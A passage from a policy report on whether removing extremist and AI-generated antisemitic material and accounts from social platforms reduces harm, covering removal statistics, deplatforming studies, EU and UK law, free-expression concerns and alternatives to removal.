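Yang and Menczer mention a narrower check, which would require platforms to challenge an account to prove that its content is organic before a large audience sees it. On a recommendation feed, the challenge could come after a post has done well in its early trials, so most users would never face it. But a witness whose footage of an attack suddenly began to spread would have to prove they were human while still at the scene.

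## Does removing material and accounts reduce the harm?

Removing an extremist group's accounts shrinks its audience on that platform, and the people who leave are mostly those with the weakest ties to the group. Committed supporters tend to come back or move elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns organised groups on platforms where people follow one another, so it applies less well to AI cartoons that recommendation feeds show to strangers.

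### How much comes down, and when

CyberWell's collection of 307 AI-made antisemitic posts shows that platforms remove such material unevenly. Its analysts found the posts with detection software, keyword searches and manual review. They kept those that fitted the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism or one of their own two categories, denying attacks on Jews and blaming Jews for staging them. They judged whether AI had made a post from platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws and what users said about it. Nearly all the posts date from June 2025 or later, and most are in English.

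The counts below follow from CyberWell's percentages.

| Platform | Posts found | Removed | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2 per cent |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67 per cent |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1 per cent |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20 per cent |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5 per cent |

The overall removal rate for the AI-made posts is higher than the 52.5 per cent that CyberWell recorded for antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025. But X, which removes the least, supplied 37 per cent of that earlier collection and only 8 per cent of this one. If X had supplied 37 per cent of the AI-made posts too, with each platform's removal rate unchanged, the overall rate would have been about 50 per cent. CyberWell also reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, so its own reports may have prompted some removals.

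Platforms removed 87 per cent of the posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence, but CyberWell warns that such posts often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of views. One Instagram account supplied 17 of the 307 posts, mainly fake news bulletins, and drew about 5.6 million of the 30.3 million views.

How quickly a platform removes material can matter more than how much it removes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clip gets 5 per cent of its eventual views in the first hour and 90 per cent within three days. A platform that removes 88 per cent of such clips after three days prevents about 9 per cent of the views. One that removes half of them after an hour prevents about 48 per cent.

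Removal looks much faster in companies' own figures. YouTube reported that 90 to 95 per cent of the 836,659 videos it removed for violent extremism in 2021 had no more than ten views. Facebook said in 2017 that it removed 99 per cent of Islamic State and al-Qaeda material before users flagged it, according to *Disrupting Daesh*, a study of jihadist accounts on Twitter. Both percentages cover only material the company found, and outsiders keep finding more. Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* describes how a small team used keyword searches to find 10,000 web addresses with terrorist content in 30 days in late 2025. After the team had alerted the platforms, 26 per cent were still online.

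### Islamic State accounts in 2026

ISD's analysts examined about 500 accounts, channels and websites that supported Islamic State in December 2025 and January 2026 (Ayad, 2026, *Coordinating Through Chaos*). They stopped after finding 350 on Facebook, although the network looked much larger. One Bengali-language supporter with 13,000 followers drew 359,000 views in a month from eight clips of the group's official videos. A TikTok account that posted clips from the group's early years drew 283,000 views.

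Much of what these accounts post is authentic footage, some of it ten years old, so the ease of producing new material cannot explain why they survive. Hash matching should work best on such footage. Language seems to be part of the reason they survive, since the Bengali and Kurdish accounts appeared to face less moderation than others.

Supporters also plan for removal. Some advertise a backup account before they lose the first, and groups on small encrypted apps, where removal is unlikely, help people find one another again. The largest Telegram channel in the sample, which presents Islamic State's announcements as neutral news, had more than 286,000 subscribers. But it had taken over a channel about a married couple's life, so many subscribers may never have chosen to follow it.

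ISD recorded more engagement with individual supporters' accounts than in its earlier work, but could not tell whether weaker moderation, platform features or new tactics had caused the rise. The sample was not designed to measure the network's size, so it cannot show whether the network grew. In 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), Ayad blames cuts to moderation teams and points out that the material was clearly branded and not borderline.

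### What happened to the audiences

Twitter's campaign against Islamic State had the most visible effect. In late 2014, when suspensions were still rare, supporters had a median of 177 followers. *Disrupting Daesh* examined 722 supporters' accounts between February and April 2017 and found a median of 14 followers. Twitter suspended at least 63 per cent of those accounts within four months, compared with 3.4 per cent over five months in Berger and Morgan's census.

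Islamic State was also losing its territory by 2017, which could have driven followers away without any suspensions. The study therefore compared its accounts with 451 that supported other jihadist groups, which Twitter pursued less. Twitter suspended more than a quarter of the Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation, but fewer than 1 per cent of the others, which had 13 times as many followers. The comparison accounts were a convenience sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that suspensions caused much of Islamic State's loss of followers on Twitter.

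Twitter had broken up the community of supporters, but they could still use the site in short bursts to share links. On 3 April 2017, 153 accounts sent 842 tweets linking to that day's official propaganda. Supporters had opened 50 of those accounts that evening for the purpose. By the end of the next day, about two-thirds of the 153 accounts were gone, but a similar number of new ones were distributing the next batch.

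The best-designed study is *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), by two researchers at Meta. It examined six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The dates depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, so the researchers could compare people whose organisation had already lost its leaders with people whose organisation had not. The data covered 26,359 people who had viewed or engaged with the removed members' posts.

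These people had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, and after the removals they saw about a tenth fewer. Part of the fall remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members. At first, the quarter who had viewed the organisation's posts most saw and posted more hate, but within two months they were seeing and posting less than they would have without the removals.

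The researchers used Facebook's own classifier to determine what counted as hateful, and they could not see what people did on other platforms. Outsiders cannot check the individual data.

A ban on only a group's official accounts may do less. Twitter banned the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, in August 2018. *Subdued but Unbroken* (Zhong and Zhang, 2025) compared more than 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's followers with a forecast based on the year before the ban. The followers used the group's hashtags less, but they linked to its favourite news sites about as often and largely kept their ties to one another. Followers are probably more committed than people who have seen only a few of a group's posts, which may be why this result is weaker than Facebook's.

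### Where people go

Europol, the European Union's police agency, organised action against jihadist channels on Telegram in October 2018 and again in November 2019. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, 2021) compared the results using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. The first action had only a modest effect, and links to other platforms increased afterwards. The second caused a large and lasting drop in posts and in the number of jihadists posting.

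| | After the 2018 action | After the 2019 action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New channels created | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts a day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Supporters opened far more channels in 2019 and posted in them frantically, but Telegram kept closing them. A channel gaining ten followers a day would have 140 after 14 days and about 3,000 after 302 days. National police forces also acted against people offline in 2019, so the deletions may not account for all of the disruption. Supporters then tried at least five other services, including Twitter.

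Deletions also weaken before-and-after counts on Telegram. Online Jihad's *The Shift in Platform Exploitation Over Time* (2020) argues that data downloaded weeks or years later is unreliable because outsiders and the groups themselves have already deleted material. It also found that jihadists were still present on a wide range of platforms after November 2019.

Closing a platform can leave its users' overall activity on fringe sites almost unchanged. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people who had agreed to let a company track their devices, and compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites. The chance that a Parler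 user visited another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones, which roughly offset the loss of Parler.

Parler's users already preferred fringe sites and had others to choose from. Casual members of a community are more likely to leave when it is disrupted. HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities* reprints a study by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson of an attempt to force a harassment forum offline. The forum survived, but its activity fell by about half. Roughly 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

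Removal may also harden the people who remain. The same forum attracted newcomers who grew more toxic in their first weeks there. Some Islamic State supporters treated a Twitter suspension as a badge of honour, and *Disrupting Daesh* suggests that the smaller community on Telegram may have been more committed. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay active on Gettr, a rival network, than people who used both. But the most committed members are also the most likely to follow a group to a new site, so a community can look more extreme after a ban even if no one in it has changed.

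### Does cheap regeneration weaken these results?

A supporter whose account is removed loses files, followers and a known name. Generative tools can replace the files but not the followers. On Twitter in 2017, losing followers was decisive because an account with 14 followers reached hardly anyone.

Losing an account matters less on a recommendation feed, which may show a new account's first video to strangers. Thomas and Wahedi expected their findings to hold best on networks where users build communities, rather than on platforms that rely more on individual recommendations. Their method also needs a core group to remove. The fans and trolls behind the "Slop Jihad" videos on TikTok have no leadership, and anyone can replace a banned user by using the same template.

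Removal will therefore probably achieve less against AI slop than it did against Islamic State's Twitter network. None of these studies followed a campaign that could use AI to replace its accounts and material, so the size of the difference is unknown. Removal should still work well against groups that depend on a known name and regular readers.

### What the law requires

National authorities in the European Union can order platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour, but at first they seldom did. *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024) reports about 350 orders by the end of 2023. *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, along with almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a platform to remove content voluntarily. Platforms removed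 the content in 92 per cent of cases after an order, but that figure does not show how often they met the one-hour deadline.

EU removal orders cover a tiny share of the material. They average about 85 a month for the whole European Union, while Tech Against Terrorism's small team found 10,000 web addresses in one month. Their use is also uneven, and the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports that Ireland's police issued one in 2025.

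The Digital Services Act, a broader European Union law, covers all illegal content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission enforces those rules itself. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms they cover, and ChatGPT to the list of search engines. Companies on either list must assess each year how their services contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content, and outside auditors check their safeguards.

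So far the Commission has used the Act mainly against problems other than extremism. Fines have reached €870 million, but 86 per cent of that fell on the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). Sarah K (2026), writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes enforcement centred on child safety and addictive design in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. The step most relevant to extremism came on 3 December 2026, when Meta made legally binding commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions (Euronews, 2026, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*).

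The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, including terrorist content, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

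### Free expression

A one-hour deadline gives a platform little time to decide whether a video is propaganda or a news report, and a platform that fears a penalty will tend to delete it. FRA, the European Union's fundamental rights agency, found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Faster deletion would add to those errors and remove more of the war footage that witnesses have posted.

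Defenders of the law point to its safeguards. *Regulating online terrorist content* explains that platforms and users can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it. But a court may take months, and a post about a protest is of little use after the protest. Authorities also send about 56 referrals for every order. A referral leaves the decision to the company, so a user who objects usually has to start with the company's complaints system.

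*Disrupting Daesh* describes a more basic argument against removal, that private companies should not police even deeply objectionable political speech. The argument is strongest for borderline content, where reasonable people disagree about what a post means, and much weaker for a clearly branded execution video. Some intelligence officers oppose removal because open accounts let them watch what supporters are doing.

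### Alternatives to removal

Thomas and Wahedi could not compare removal with labels or counter-messages, and the other options have had less testing.

Demotion means leaving a post up but no longer recommending it. It suits borderline content because a mistaken demotion reduces the post's reach without removing it. The closest evidence concerns Reddit's quarantines, which restrict access to a community without banning it. Zhong and Zhang cite research showing that quarantines hindered recruitment. Demotion does not stop supporters who already know where to find the material, and it is hard to challenge because platforms rarely tell users about it.

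Limits on new accounts would address regeneration most directly. A platform could cap how many videos an account may post in its first weeks, or hold back wide recommendation until the account has some history. A banned user who had to wait a month to reach a large audience would gain much less from opening a replacement account. The delay would also affect every honest newcomer, including witnesses to an attack, so a platform would need a quick human review for such cases. Operators could still avoid the limits by buying older accounts.

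Warning screens make viewers choose whether to see violent material before it appears. They suit footage with news value, since the recording stays available to journalists and investigators. ISD found Islamic State videos on Facebook that showed killings and had no warning screen. A screen would probably not deter a supporter, but it would spare people who had never looked for the video.

Counter-messages are meant to change people's minds. Ayad recommends that governments address the grievances that Islamic State's supporters exploit, such as injustices against Muslims in Africa and Asia, and act on them. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that arguments against a false belief can work about as well as arguments for it, at least in a long conversation with a willing participant. But in a social media feed, a government video about tolerance is unlikely to draw many viewers away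 from entertaining extremist videos.
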